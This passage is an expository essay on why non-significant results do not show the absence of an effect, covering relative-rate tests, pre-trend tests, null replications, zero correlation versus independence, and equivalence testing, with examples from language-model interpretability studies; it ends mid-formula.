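Readers can make a similar mistake within a single study when they compare subgroups by whether each result is significant. *The association between the use of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs and atrial fibrillation* (2013) examined 7,280 patients in Taiwan and found no significant association between selective COX-2 inhibitors and atrial fibrillation, except in people with chronic kidney disease (odds ratio 1.66) or lung disease (1.71). The abstract gives neither a test of the difference between subgroups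 nor an estimate for COX-2 users as a whole, so it doesn't establish that the drugs are risky only for those two groups.

Later research mostly supports a modest association. HealthDay's *NSAID Use Linked to Increased Risk of Incident A-Fib* (2014) describes a meta-analysis of five studies that put the relative risk for NSAIDs at 1.12. Consultant360's *NSAIDs and AF Risk* describes a comparison of 28,529 Taiwanese patients with as many controls, in which the risk was 18% higher. The risk may also differ between drugs. The review *Exploring Anti-Inflammatory Treatment as Upstream Therapy in the Management of Atrial Fibrillation* cites a Swedish cohort of 7 million people in which the COX-2 inhibitor etoricoxib had a hazard ratio of 1.35 (1.19 to 1.54), but celecoxib, another COX-2 inhibitor, showed no association. These studies don't establish that the drugs cause atrial fibrillation, because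 people often take painkillers for illnesses that might themselves raise the risk.

### The molecular clock

The closest parallel to the argument for universality is in evolutionary biology, where biologists took failures to reject equal rates as support for a universal rate. According to the molecular clock hypothesis, DNA changes accumulate at the same steady rate in different lineages. If so, a biologist can measure the rate in a lineage with well-dated fossils, count the DNA differences between two other species, and calculate when their ancestors separated.

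Biologists check whether two species have evolved at the same rate by comparing both with a third, more distant relative. In a simple version of this relative-rate test, they count the positions in a gene where species A differs from the other two (a) and where species B does (b). If A and B have changed at the same rate since they separated, a and b should be about equal. The test rejects equal rates at the usual 5% level when (a − b)²/(a + b) exceeds 3.84.

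Suppose A evolves 1.5 times as fast as B and the gene has 50 such positions. On average, 30 of them will belong to A and 20 to B, which gives (30 − 20)²/50 = 2. That is far from significant, and the test has only about 29% power. It would need about 195 positions to reach 80% power. If A evolves twice as fast as B, the power with 50 positions is only about 66%.

*The Power of Relative Rates Tests Depends on the Data* (Bromham, Penny and colleagues, 2000) measured the power of a widely used relative rates test. With most of the sequences commonly used for dating, the test was unlikely to detect that one lineage had evolved 1.5 to 4 times as fast as the other. Biologists already knew that mice and rats evolve faster than great apes, but the test would have missed this in many of the genes used to date the split between rodents and primates.

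An undetected difference in rates distorts the estimated dates. If rodents change twice as fast as primates, the two lineages together accumulate 1.5 times as much change as they would if both changed at the primate rate. A clock set to the primate rate would then date a split that happened 80 million years ago to 120 million years ago. Bromham and colleagues concluded that studies had probably overestimated the age of the rodent-primate split for this reason.

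Many researchers used the test as a filter, keeping only the genes that passed. Short genes with few differences tend to pass however unequal the rates are, so the filter favours the least informative data. Averaging over many such genes doesn't solve the problem if the same lineage evolves faster in most of them. Biologists now often use "relaxed clock" methods, which let the rate vary between branches and estimate by how much. Among closely related species, a single rate can still be a good approximation.

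### Trends before a policy

Economists can estimate how a higher minimum wage affects employment by comparing the change in employment in a state that raised its minimum wage with the change in a neighbouring state that did not. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if employment in the two states would have followed parallel trends without the new law. Nobody can observe that, so economists usually test whether the trends differed before the law changed. If the difference is not significant, they often treat the parallel trends assumption as confirmed.

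In *Pretest with Caution*, Roth (2022) calculated the power of tests for differences in trend in a set of papers from leading economics journals. The tests would often miss differences large enough to bias the results by about as much as the effects the papers had estimated. Roth also showed that relying on studies that pass the test can make the bias worse.

In an invented example, an economist measures the employment gap between the two states once a year for three years, and the law takes effect after the second. The law does not change the gap, which is widening steadily for other reasons. The economist uses the change from year 1 to year 2 to test for earlier trends, and the change from year 2 to year 3 to estimate the law's effect. The measurement errors are independent and of similar size every year, and the true yearly change is 1.96 standard errors.

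The test of earlier trends then misses the widening gap half the time. Without the test, half of all studies would report a significant effect of a law that had none. Among studies that pass the test, two-thirds report one, and the average estimated effect rises from 1.96 to about 2.36 standard errors. This happens because a study is more likely to pass when chance makes the gap in year 2 look small, and the same error makes the jump to year 3 look large.

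Statisticians have proposed equivalence tests as an alternative. Bilinski and Hatfield suggested in 2018 that researchers estimate the effect with and without allowing for different trends, and require the two estimates to differ by less than a threshold chosen in advance. Dette and Schumann (2024) developed tests whose null hypothesis is that the earlier trends differ by at least a stated amount. Both approaches make it harder for a small, noisy study to pass. The economist still has to argue that trends that were parallel before the law would have stayed parallel without it.

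A test of earlier trends, like a null correlation used to rule something out, is meant to exclude a competing explanation. Either test can miss an explanation strong enough to account for the whole finding.

### Null results that "replicated"

Repeating a study and getting a second non-significant result does not show that there is no effect, though two such results can look more convincing than one. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which repeated experiments from prominent cancer papers, included 15 effects that the original researchers had reported as null. It counted a replication as successful if both the original and the new result were non-significant, and 11 of the 15 met this criterion.

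Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, point out that if a null result counts as replicated whenever the new study is also non-significant, researchers can almost always succeed by making the new study small enough. If there is a real effect and each study has 30% power, both will miss it 49% of the time. The error rate is much lower when researchers try to replicate a positive result and require significance in both studies. If there is no effect, both will be significant at the 5% level only 0.25% of the time.

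Pawel and colleagues reanalysed the 15 pairs with an equivalence test. They treated an effect as negligible if the difference between the groups was smaller than 0.74 standard deviations, a generous limit given that psychologists and medical researchers conventionally call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Only 4 of the 15 pairs supported a negligible effect in both studies. Reaching 11 would have required a limit of more than two standard deviations. They also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how many times better one hypothesis predicted the data than another. Only one pair had Bayes factors of more than 3 in favour of no effect in both studies.

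The project counted both of the following pairs of studies as successes under its original criterion, although only the second provided some evidence of no effect. In the first pair, both studies were very small, and their estimates were large enough to fall outside even the generous limit. The Bayes factors slightly favoured an effect. In the second pair, the studies were larger and the estimates were close to zero. The data were 5 times as likely under no effect as under an effect in the original study, and 4.1 times as likely in the replication. The equivalence test came close to the same conclusion, with p-values of 0.06 and 0.04.

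The second pair shows that a non-significant effect can turn out to be negligible. The original researchers may still be right about the remaining pairs that failed the equivalence test, because the data could not settle the question. Pawel and colleagues reached similar results for four null findings from replication projects in psychology and experimental philosophy, three of which were inconclusive. They acknowledge that choosing a limit after seeing the data is controversial, and recommend that researchers familiar with the subject choose one in advance.

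More data can often resolve such cases, as it did for right turns on red, but the supply is sometimes limited. A gene has only so many positions, and nobody can observe how a state would have developed without the law it passed. Interpretability researchers often face a limit like the biologist's, because there are only so many independently developed families of language models.

### How common the misreading is

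Farrar, Vernouillet and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research*, collected 283 articles that made a claim in their title or abstract based on a non-significant result. Of the 44 titles with such a claim, 37 (84%) presented the result as the absence of an effect, as did 64% of the relevant statements in abstracts and 41% of those in results sections. Titles and abstracts, the parts most people read, were worded less cautiously than results sections. In results sections, 52% of statements correctly described the finding as non-significant, compared with 26% in abstracts and none in titles.

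These percentages apply only to articles that made claims from non-significant results, and they measure wording rather than belief. Farrar and colleagues acknowledge that some scientists may write "no difference" as shorthand for "no significant difference" and understand it that way. Their coding was also strict, since it counted "no evidence of an effect" as a claim of no effect. But the p-values were also a concern. If there had been no effects to find, the non-significant p-values should have spread evenly between 0.05 and 1. Their distribution was instead consistent with tests that often lacked the power to detect effects of interest. Fewer than 5% of the articles discussed effect sizes.

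Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined the discussion sections of psychology articles published between 2009 and 2021. They estimated that about four in five of the articles that discussed a non-significant finding interpreted it as meaning there was no effect.

Statisticians have warned for decades against reading "no significant effect" as "no effect". Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, argue that more warnings are unlikely to be enough. Researchers often need to show that an effect is absent or negligible, and the standard significance test cannot show this.

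## Why zero correlation is not independence

Even if the true correlation between model size and similarity were exactly zero, the fourth step of the argument, from zero correlation to independence, would not follow.

Two quantities X and Y are independent if, for every set A of values that X could take and every set B that Y could take,

P(X in A and Y in B) = P(X in A) × P(Y in B)

If similarity is independent of size, small and large models have the same average score, the same spread of scores, and the same share of scores above 0.6.

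The correlation reflects only one aspect of how X and Y are related. Its numerator is the covariance, E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], where E is the population average. Independence makes E[XY] equal to E[X]E[Y], so the covariance is zero and so is ρ. The reverse does not hold. Let X take the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability, and let Y = X².

| X | Y | X minus its mean (0) | Y minus its mean (2) | Product |
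|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The products add up to zero, so ρ = 0, although X determines Y completely. X and Y are not independent, because X = 2 and Y = 4 occur together with probability 1/5, while their separate probabilities multiply to 1/5 × 2/5 = 2/25. Spearman's rank correlation is also zero.

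Independence requires every function of X to be uncorrelated with every function of Y, but ρ measures only the correlation between X and Y themselves. Zero correlation is enough in a few special cases. Zhang (2016) points out in *BET on Independence* that it implies independence when X and Y each have only two possible values. For example, X could be whether a model is an instruct version, and Y whether it contains a particular circuit.

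The best-known exception concerns jointly normal variables. When X and Y are scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, their joint density is proportional to

exp[−(x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (2(1 − ρ²))]

If x and y are jointly normal and ρ = 0, the term containing both variables disappears and their density splits into one factor for x and one for y, so they are independent. Joint normality requires every weighted sum of x and y to be normal, not just each variable on its own. Data on language models are unlikely to meet this condition, because developers choose model sizes deliberately, often releasing a few widely spaced ones, and most similarity scores have a maximum.

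Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, give an example of two variables that are uncorrelated but dependent, and not jointly normal. They take two independent normal variables and multiply both by a third, Z. The products are uncorrelated, but both tend to be far from zero when Z is, so their squares have a correlation of 0.25. Similarity scores could depend on model size in a related way. They might average 0.6 at every size but range from 0.3 to 0.9 among small models and from 0.55 to 0.65 among large ones.

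### How a real dependence can produce a correlation near zero

Similarity may have a curved relation to model size, peaking at middle sizes. Suppose eight models, each twice the size of the one before, score 0.56, 0.62, 0.66, 0.68, 0.68, 0.66, 0.62 and 0.56. The rise cancels the fall, so r = 0 and p = 1. The four smallest models alone would give r = 0.98, and the four largest −0.98. A plot would show the pattern, as would a regression that included the square of size.

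Similarity may rise with model size in one family and fall in another. For example, it may rise steadily from 0.55 to 0.70 across four models in one family and fall steadily from 0.70 to 0.55 across four models of the same sizes in another. The correlation is then 1 in the first family, −1 in the second, and zero when the two are pooled.

A test of the overall trend can miss the slopes even when they do not cancel exactly. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested whether models use the same internal mechanism for a grammatical rule in different languages. In four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, they located a direction of internal activity that controlled, for example, whether the model continued with a singular or a plural verb in one language. They then manipulated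 the same direction while the model read another language. Across nine positions in three kinds of sentence, model size had no significant overall effect on how well the manipulation transferred. At three of those positions, though, transfer declined with the grammatical distance between the languages, and the decline was significantly steeper in the larger models.

This evidence is tentative. Two of the models have about 1 billion parameters and the other two have about 3 billion, so the interaction could reflect some other difference between the models. With only four models, a test of the overall effect of size also has very little power. The estimated overall effect was larger than the interaction at eight of the nine positions.

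**Restricted range.** A correlation shrinks if the sample covers only a narrow range of the attribute. Suppose the relation is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, and the attribute's standard deviation in the sample is u times its standard deviation in the full population. The correlation in the sample is then

r = uρ / √(1 − ρ² + u²ρ²)

With ρ = 0.65 and u = 0.25, r is only 0.21.

The translation study by Mathewson provides a real example. The model, a version of Meta's NLLB-200 with 600 million parameters, converts text in any of 200 languages into a common internal representation. Mathewson entered the words for the basic concepts either on their own or inside a fixed English sentence. For each pair of languages, Mathewson calculated an embedding distance, the average distance between the two languages' representations of the same concept. A database of phonetic transcriptions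 supplied a lexical distance, which measures how different the languages' basic words sound. The 88 languages with both measures form 3,828 pairs, and with the words inside the English sentence the two distances correlated as follows:

| Relationship between the languages | Pairs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same subfamily, such as Romance or Bantu | 321 | 0.65 |
| Different branches of Indo-European | 374 | 0.10 |
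| Unrelated families | 3,133 | 0.04 |
| All pairs | 3,828 | 0.13 |

Nearly all the lexical distances between unrelated languages lie between 0.90 and 1.00, so there is little variation for anything to correlate with. Someone who had only these languages would probably conclude that the model's representations had nothing to do with how similar languages sound. Within subfamilies the correlation is high, and writing systems do not explain it, since it was still 0.57 among the 53 pairs that use different scripts.

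Restricted range may not be the whole explanation. By the formula above, which is only approximate for rank correlations, the spread would have to shrink about twentyfold to reduce the correlation from 0.65 to 0.04. The small differences that remain between unrelated languages probably reflect chance resemblances more than shared history, so the model may not track them.

The same issue affects the two null correlations that Mathewson uses to rule out similar spelling (R² = 0.012) and similar sound (R² = 0.000) as explanations for shared concepts. The core words seldom look alike across languages; their average spelling similarity is 0.13. For 60 international loanwords, such as *coffee* and *radio*, the average was 0.26. The loanwords' representations also matched more closely across languages than those of 60 ordinary nouns (0.89 compared with 0.78), which Mathewson attributes to the shared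 spelling. If so, spelling does affect the representations, and the null result for spelling applies only to vocabulary that rarely looks alike across languages.

A figure caption in the paper nevertheless describes over 98.7% of the variance as "independent of surface-form overlap". R² is the share of variance that a straight-line fit accounts for. The rest is uncorrelated with overlap by construction, but it could still depend on overlap in some other way.

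Mathewson also compared only languages with different writing systems, whose words cannot share letters. Among these languages, different concepts were 2.60 times as far apart as the same concept in different languages, slightly more than the ratio of 2.46 for all languages. This is better evidence against the spelling explanation than either null correlation.

Mathewson's results also suggest how mixing groups can hide a relation. Across the 101 core concepts, the number of pieces the model splits a word into did not significantly predict how closely its representations matched (R² = 0.037, p = 0.055). Among 112 concrete nouns, words with fewer pieces matched much more closely (p < 0.000001). The core list includes pronouns, which go against the pattern among nouns because they have few pieces but match poorly. The two analyses used different sets of languages, so the comparison is not exact.

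**Measurement error.** The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from real differences rather than noise. Random noise increases the variance of each measurement but leaves their covariance unchanged, so the correlation between the measurements is

r = ρ√(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Suppose a researcher correlates a similarity score with the amount of French in each model's training data. The score has a reliability of 0.5 because the researcher used only a small sample of text, and the amount of French has a reliability of 0.6 because outsiders have to estimate it. A true correlation of 0.5 then becomes 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.27. Detecting a correlation of 0.27 with 80% power would take about 100 models, rather than the 29 needed for a correlation of 0.5.

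Adding models makes the estimate more precise, but it still converges to 0.27. To correct for noise, the researcher has to estimate the reliability of the measurements, for instance by scoring every model on two separate samples of text and correlating the results. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. If both measurements rely on the same benchmark, shared errors can raise the correlation or cancel it.

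### A correlation that depends on the amount of training data

A sample can also fail to show a dependence because it holds another condition fixed. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, trained small English language models (125 million parameters), each on either 100 megabytes or 1 gigabyte of text machine-translated from one of 24 languages. Kunz then gave the models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often they assigned the grammatical one a higher probability.

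With 100 megabytes, Kunz found no significant correlation between this accuracy and the size of the original corpus, the diversity of its translated vocabulary, or the source language's grammatical similarity to English. All three correlations were between -0.11 and 0.11. With 1 gigabyte, the correlation with grammatical similarity was 0.61. A researcher who had trained only the first set of models might have concluded that the source language's grammar made no difference.

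Kunz links the earlier null result to the narrow range of accuracies at 100 megabytes, from 63.3% to 67.7%. The published scores don't support this explanation very well. For the 19 languages with enough text for both scales, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 1.1 percentage points at 100 megabytes and 1.2 at 1 gigabyte. Leaving out the five languages with too little text also barely changed the correlation at 100 megabytes, which was then 0.10. Perhaps models need a certain amount of training text before the source language's grammar affects their own, or perhaps the scores of the less-trained models are noisier.

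The size of the change is also uncertain. Only 17 languages had data for the 1-gigabyte correlation, and the rank correlation was just 0.32, which suggests that a few extreme languages account for much of the 0.61. Williams' test of the difference between the two scales gives p ≈ 0.02 for ordinary correlations and p ≈ 0.10 for ranks, using the published accuracies to fill in the missing correlation.

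Vocabulary diversity showed the reverse pattern when Kunz measured how well the models predicted ordinary English text. With 100 megabytes of data, models trained on more diverse vocabulary made better predictions (r = −0.56 with perplexity, a measure of prediction error). With 1 gigabyte, the correlation was 0.06. A study using only one of these amounts would therefore have missed a relation that appeared at the other.

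### Broader measures of dependence

Some measures, such as the distance correlation, detect curved and irregular relations as well as straight lines. To calculate it, a researcher lists how far apart each pair of models is in size, and makes a second list for similarity. The researcher then adjusts both lists for models that are far from all the others and measures how well the lists agree. The population value is zero only if the two quantities are independent. In the five-point example with Y = X², the distance correlation is 0.52.

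Kernel tests, such as the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, search a very large family of curved functions for any correlation between a function of X and a function of Y. Mutual information measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. In the five-point example it is 1.52 bits, which is the entire uncertainty about Y.

Researchers can obtain a p-value for any of these by shuffling the similarity scores among the models many times and counting how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large as the observed one. As with an ordinary correlation, the test assumes that the models are independent observations.

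According to Zhang, most tests of this kind will detect any particular dependence if the sample is large enough, but no single sample size is enough for every dependence. Zhang's example is a pattern that starts as a large X drawn across a square. Each further level doubles the number of rows and columns of Xs, so the fourth level is a grid of 64 small Xs. Knowing a point's horizontal position then narrows its vertical position to at most 16 values, so the two are strongly dependent. The pattern is easy to see in a scatterplot of 20,000 points. In Zhang's simulations, many of the usual tests had essentially no power to detect it.

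A test of independence can miss even a perfect dependence. Chatterjee's correlation coefficient is 0 when X and Y are independent and 1 when Y is an exact function of X. *On the lack of weak continuity of Chatterjee's correlation coefficient* (2024) shows that for any sufficiently regular test, there is some distribution with a coefficient of 1 for which the test rejects independence barely more often than it would if X and Y were independent.

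These constructions are extreme, and similarity between language models is unlikely to vary with size in a grid of 64 crosses. If the sample is large enough, a non-rejection from a distance correlation or kernel test is evidence against simple, strong relations. It doesn't rule out relations that are too weak or too intricate to detect with the number of models tested. With a dozen models, these include many ordinary curves.

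### Why no test can establish exact independence

To establish independence, a researcher would need a test that rarely indicates independence when the quantities are dependent. Suppose a test on n models has at most a 5% chance of indicating independence whenever size and similarity are dependent in any way. How often can it indicate independence when they are independent?

For any population in which model size and similarity score vary independently, we can construct a second population with the same sizes and scores in which the largest models have the highest scores. A mixture draws each model from the first population with probability 1 − ε and from the second with probability ε. The mixture has the same overall distributions of size and score, but large models have slightly higher scores on average than small ones. Size and score are therefore dependent in the mixture for any ε above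 zero, however small.

The probability that all n models in a sample from the mixture come from the independent population is (1 − ε)ⁿ. In that case, the test behaves exactly as it would if the whole population were independent. Therefore

(1 − ε)ⁿ × (chance of declaring independence when it is true) ≤ (chance of declaring it for the mixture) ≤ 0.05

and the chance of declaring independence when it is true is at most 0.05/(1 − ε)ⁿ. With 12 models and ε = 0.001, this is 0.0506. Since ε can be as small as we like, the limit is 0.05 for any number of models. The test's power cannot exceed its error rate, so a researcher would do just as well to ignore the data and declare independence at random 5% of the time.

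The argument works because every independent distribution has dependent ones arbitrarily close to it. *A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs* (2020) gives a general rule, which it credits to Romano (2004). No test can guarantee power above its error rate against every alternative if the two hypotheses contain distributions that are arbitrarily close in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

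A researcher can establish dependence, but not independence, with a limited risk of error. Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, explain such asymmetries by showing that the hypotheses statistics can verify are exactly the "open" ones. An open hypothesis that is true of one distribution is also true of all sufficiently similar distributions. Dependence is open because a small enough change to a dependent distribution leaves it dependent, but independence is not, because an arbitrarily small change can destroy it.

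Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements*, prove similar results for data recorded with limited precision. Their criteria do allow a procedure that eventually settles on the right answer, whether that is independence or dependence, as the sample grows without limit. But at no sample size can the researcher cap the risk of wrongly declaring independence. (A claim that the correlation lies below a stated bound is easier to support, and equivalence tests can do so under suitable assumptions.)

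### Conditional independence

Researchers often want to know whether similarity depends on an attribute when something else is held fixed, for example whether architecture matters among models of the same size. If it does not, similarity and architecture are conditionally independent given size. Shah and Peters proved an impossibility result about conditional independence too, but it concerns a different task.

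The mixture argument rules out establishing independence, but tests can still detect dependence. A test that shuffles the scores keeps false alarms at 5% and can detect many kinds of dependence. Shah and Peters show that when the variable held fixed is continuous, even detecting conditional dependence is impossible without further assumptions, because any test that keeps false alarms at 5% for every conditionally independent distribution has at most 5% power against any alternative.

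The reason for Shah and Peters's result is also different. When size is continuous, no two models in a sample have exactly the same size, so an apparent link between similarity and another attribute at a fixed size could also arise if both followed size in an extremely jagged way. We cannot rule this out from the data, since mixtures of such jagged distributions can imitate any dependence. Closeness between single distributions can't explain the result, because Shah and Peters found alternatives that lie at least 1/24 away, in total variation distance, from every conditionally independent distribution with the same bounds on its values.

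*A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (2026) covers both kinds of failure. It characterizes when a test's worst-case power can exceed its worst-case error rate. According to Boeken and colleagues, this is possible only if mixtures of distributions from one hypothesis are separated, in a suitable mathematical sense, from mixtures of distributions from the other.

Weaker error control helps only partly. A researcher could require the false-alarm rate to approach 5% for each conditionally independent distribution as the sample grows, but let the pace vary between distributions. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (2026) shows that such tests can detect many alternatives, but none can guarantee that its detection rate will exceed the false-alarm rate by a fixed amount against all of them.

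Conditional independence becomes easier to test under certain assumptions. If the variables are jointly normal, it is equivalent to a partial correlation of zero, meaning that no correlation remains after adjusting linearly for the variable held fixed. If that variable has only a few values, such as model family, researchers can test within each value and combine the results. For a continuous variable such as size, Boeken and colleagues show that it is enough to assume that the distribution of either similarity or the other attribute changes gradually with size. This assumption would fail for similarity if some ability and its associated representations appeared abruptly at a certain scale.

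## Equivalence tests for a correlation

An equivalence test can show that a correlation is small, though no test can establish that it is exactly zero. The researcher first chooses an equivalence bound Δ, the size below which a correlation counts as negligible. The null hypothesis is that the true correlation is at least that strong in either direction (|ρ| ≥ Δ), and the alternative is that it is weaker (|ρ| < Δ). A researcher who rejects the null hypothesis can call the correlation negligible, with at most a 5% risk of doing so when it isn't.

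An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. With an ordinary significance test, a small sample helps a researcher who hopes to find no correlation. Goertzen and Cribbie note in *Detecting a lack of association* (2010) that a researcher with only three observations would almost always get a nonsignificant result. To claim a negligible correlation with an equivalence test, the researcher has to reject the hypothesis that the correlation is too large to be negligible, and a small sample makes that harder.

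### From drug trials to correlations

In *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (2025), a guide for biologists, Halsey traces equivalence testing to the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann, who proposed testing whether two means differ by less than the smallest difference that matters. It became important in drug regulation because makers of generic drugs have to show that the body absorbs their version about as well as the original.

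For years, drug companies often declared two drugs equivalent if a test found no significant difference at the 5% level and had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference large enough to matter. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) showed that, under this rule, more precise data can prevent drugs from being declared equivalent. Suppose that differences of 20 units or more matter, and that a small study finds a difference of 10 with a standard error of 6. The rule declares the drugs equivalent. If a more precise study finds the same difference with a standard error of 2, the rule does not declare them equivalent because the difference is significant, even though this study is much better evidence that the difference is below 20.

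Schuirmann, who worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, compared this rule with two one-sided tests (TOST), one against each limit. TOST gives the opposite result for both studies. In the precise study, the observed difference lies 5 standard errors below the limit of 20, which is enough to show equivalence. In the imprecise study, it lies only 1.7 standard errors below, and a study of that size needs 1.8. Regulators now use a version of TOST. Tomek and colleagues explain that a generic drug passes if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of its absorption to the original's lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

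Goertzen and Cribbie adapted TOST to correlations. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) then gave psychologists a spreadsheet and an R package for running it. He thought earlier attempts to introduce such tests had failed partly for lack of easy-to-use software.

### The two one-sided tests

The calculation uses the Fisher transformation, which gives a correlation from n independent observations a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). With z = atanh(r) and z_Δ = atanh(Δ), the two test statistics are

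Z_U = (z − z_Δ) · √(n − 3)

Z_L = (z + z_Δ) · √(n − 3)

Z_U measures how far the observed correlation lies below the upper bound, in standard errors. The researcher rejects ρ ≥ Δ at the 5% level if Z_U is −1.645 or lower. Z_L measures how far the correlation lies above the lower bound, and the researcher rejects ρ ≤ −Δ if Z_L is 1.645 or higher. (The rule for correlations in Lakens's paper has these signs reversed.) The p-values are Φ(Z_U) and 1 − Φ(Z_L). Both must be below 0.05 to conclude equivalence, so reporting the larger one is enough.

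The two tests don't need a stricter threshold, although running more than one test usually calls for it. If the true correlation is Δ or more, a researcher can wrongly declare equivalence only by rejecting ρ ≥ Δ, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other test to reject as well cannot make this error more common.

A confidence interval gives the same decision. The upper test rejects when z + 1.645 standard errors is below z_Δ, and the lower test rejects when z − 1.645 standard errors is above −z_Δ. Both therefore reject exactly when the interval z ± 1.645/√(n − 3) lies between −z_Δ and z_Δ. This is a 90% interval because it leaves out 5% on each side. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of reforms in statistics, warns readers to check which interval applies: at the 5% level, the 95% interval matches an ordinary two-sided test and the 90% interval matches TOST.

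TOST also shows when the Neyman-Pearson defence of a non-rejection works. A non-significant correlation is within 1.96 standard errors of zero on Fisher's scale. If the test had 95% power at Δ, then Δ is about 3.60 standard errors from zero, so the correlation is at least 1.64 standard errors below Δ and also passes TOST. By this reasoning, the non-significant correlations in *T-FIX* do support the claim that each true correlation is below 0.35, whether or not that counts as negligible. With the usual 80% power, Δ is only 2.80 standard errors from zero, so a non-significant correlation may be only 0.84 standard errors below it, which is too close to rule Δ out.

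### Sound and spelling in the translation model

Mathewson reported two null correlations across 101 basic concepts as evidence that a translation model does not match words across languages just because they look or sound alike. The published p-values imply correlations of about 0.110 for spelling and 0.009 for sound. With a bound of Δ = 0.2, chosen here only for illustration, z_Δ is 0.203. With n = 101, √(n − 3) is 9.90.

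| | Similar sound | Similar spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation r | 0.009 | 0.110 |
| p-value of the ordinary test | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Z_U | −1.92 | −0.91 |
| p-value against ρ ≥ 0.2 | 0.028 | 0.18 |
| Z_L | 2.10 | 3.10 |
| p-value against ρ ≤ −0.2 | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| 90% interval for ρ | −0.16 to 0.17 | −0.06 to 0.27 |

The correlation with sound passes the equivalence test (p = 0.028), so the data support the claim that it is weaker than 0.2. The correlation with spelling fails (p = 0.18), because the true value could be as high as 0.27. Mathewson lists sound and spelling in one sentence as factors that do not significantly predict convergence, so a reader would have no reason to think one result was better supported than the other.

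Even the result for sound passes narrowly. The 95% interval, which a stricter researcher might use, extends just beyond the bound, to 0.204.

### Four possible outcomes

A researcher can run an ordinary significance test and an equivalence test on the same correlation. Lakens points out that this gives four possible outcomes, shown here with Δ = 0.2:

| Significant? | Equivalent? | Example | Ordinary p | 90% interval |
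|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Mathewson's correlation with sound: r = 0.009, n = 101 | 0.93 | −0.16 to 0.17 |
| No | No | Mathewson's correlation with spelling: r = 0.110, n = 101 | 0.27 | −0.06 to 0.27 |
| Yes | Yes | Invented: r = 0.08, n = 2,000 | 0.0003 | 0.04 to 0.12 |
| Yes | No | Kunz's correlation between grammatical similarity and accuracy: r = 0.61, n = 17 | 0.009 | 0.26 to 0.82 |

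The correlation with spelling is undetermined because the data rule out neither zero nor 0.2. In the invented example, the correlation is almost certainly not zero but is well below 0.2. A researcher would report that similarity depends on the attribute if they ran only the significance test, and that the dependence is negligible if they ran only the equivalence test. These statements are compatible, and a good report would include both.

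To show that a correlation is larger in magnitude than Δ, a researcher needs a minimum-effect test, whose null hypothesis is |ρ| ≤ Δ; failing an equivalence test is not enough. Kunz's correlation passes the minimum-effect test at Δ = 0.2 (p ≈ 0.03), since its whole 90% interval lies above 0.2, though a few extreme languages may account for much of the correlation. A correlation of 0.25 from 101 observations also differs significantly from zero and fails the equivalence test, but its 90% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.40. Because that interval includes 0.2, the correlation fails the minimum-effect test too, and the researcher can say that a correlation exists but not whether it is negligible.

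A non-inferiority test uses only one of the two bounds. The name comes from drug trials in which a new drug can be better than the old one by any amount but must not be worse by more than a set margin. For a correlation, the test makes sense when only one direction matters. If the translation model relied on spelling, concepts with similar words would converge more, so only a positive correlation would support that explanation. Mathewson could therefore have tested only the upper bound and obtained the same results, because the larger p-value in both cases came from that bound.

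A non-inferiority test can't support a claim that two quantities are unrelated. Jeong's correlation between model size and the position of the best layer was −0.48 in twelve models. Assuming the models are independent, the test rejects ρ ≥ 0.2 (p = 0.015), but only because the correlation is so strongly negative.

### How many models an equivalence test needs

If the true correlation is zero, the observed one can fall too close to either bound, so the power of TOST is

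power = 2Φ(√(n − 3) · atanh(Δ) − 1.645) − 1

or zero if this is negative. For 80% power, Φ has to equal 0.9, which gives n ≈ 3 + (2.93/atanh Δ)². This is about 10% more than a significance test needs to detect a correlation of size Δ.

| Δ | Smallest n at which r = 0 passes | n for 80% power if ρ = 0 | n for 80% power if ρ = Δ/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 272 | 854 | 2,448 |
| 0.2 | 69 | 212 | 593 |
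| 0.3 | 32 | 93 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 32 | 75 |

The last column matters because two attributes of real models are rarely completely uncorrelated. If the true correlation is half of Δ, the researcher needs two to three times as many models as if it were zero. In *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients*, Shieh (2021) calculated that 80% power at Δ = 0.2 would require 2,326 observations if the true correlation were 0.15.

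Few studies of language models have samples close to these sizes. With twelve models, an observed correlation of zero has a 90% interval from −0.50 to 0.50. To pass the equivalence test at Δ = 0.5, the observed correlation would have to be within about 0.001 of zero, which would happen in roughly one study in 400 if ρ were zero. With six models, an observed correlation of zero rules out only true correlations stronger than 0.74, and with thirty, those stronger than 0.31.

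A researcher can report such limits without claiming equivalence. The smallest bound that the data can rule out is the exclusion bound,

tanh(|z| + 1.645/√(n − 3))

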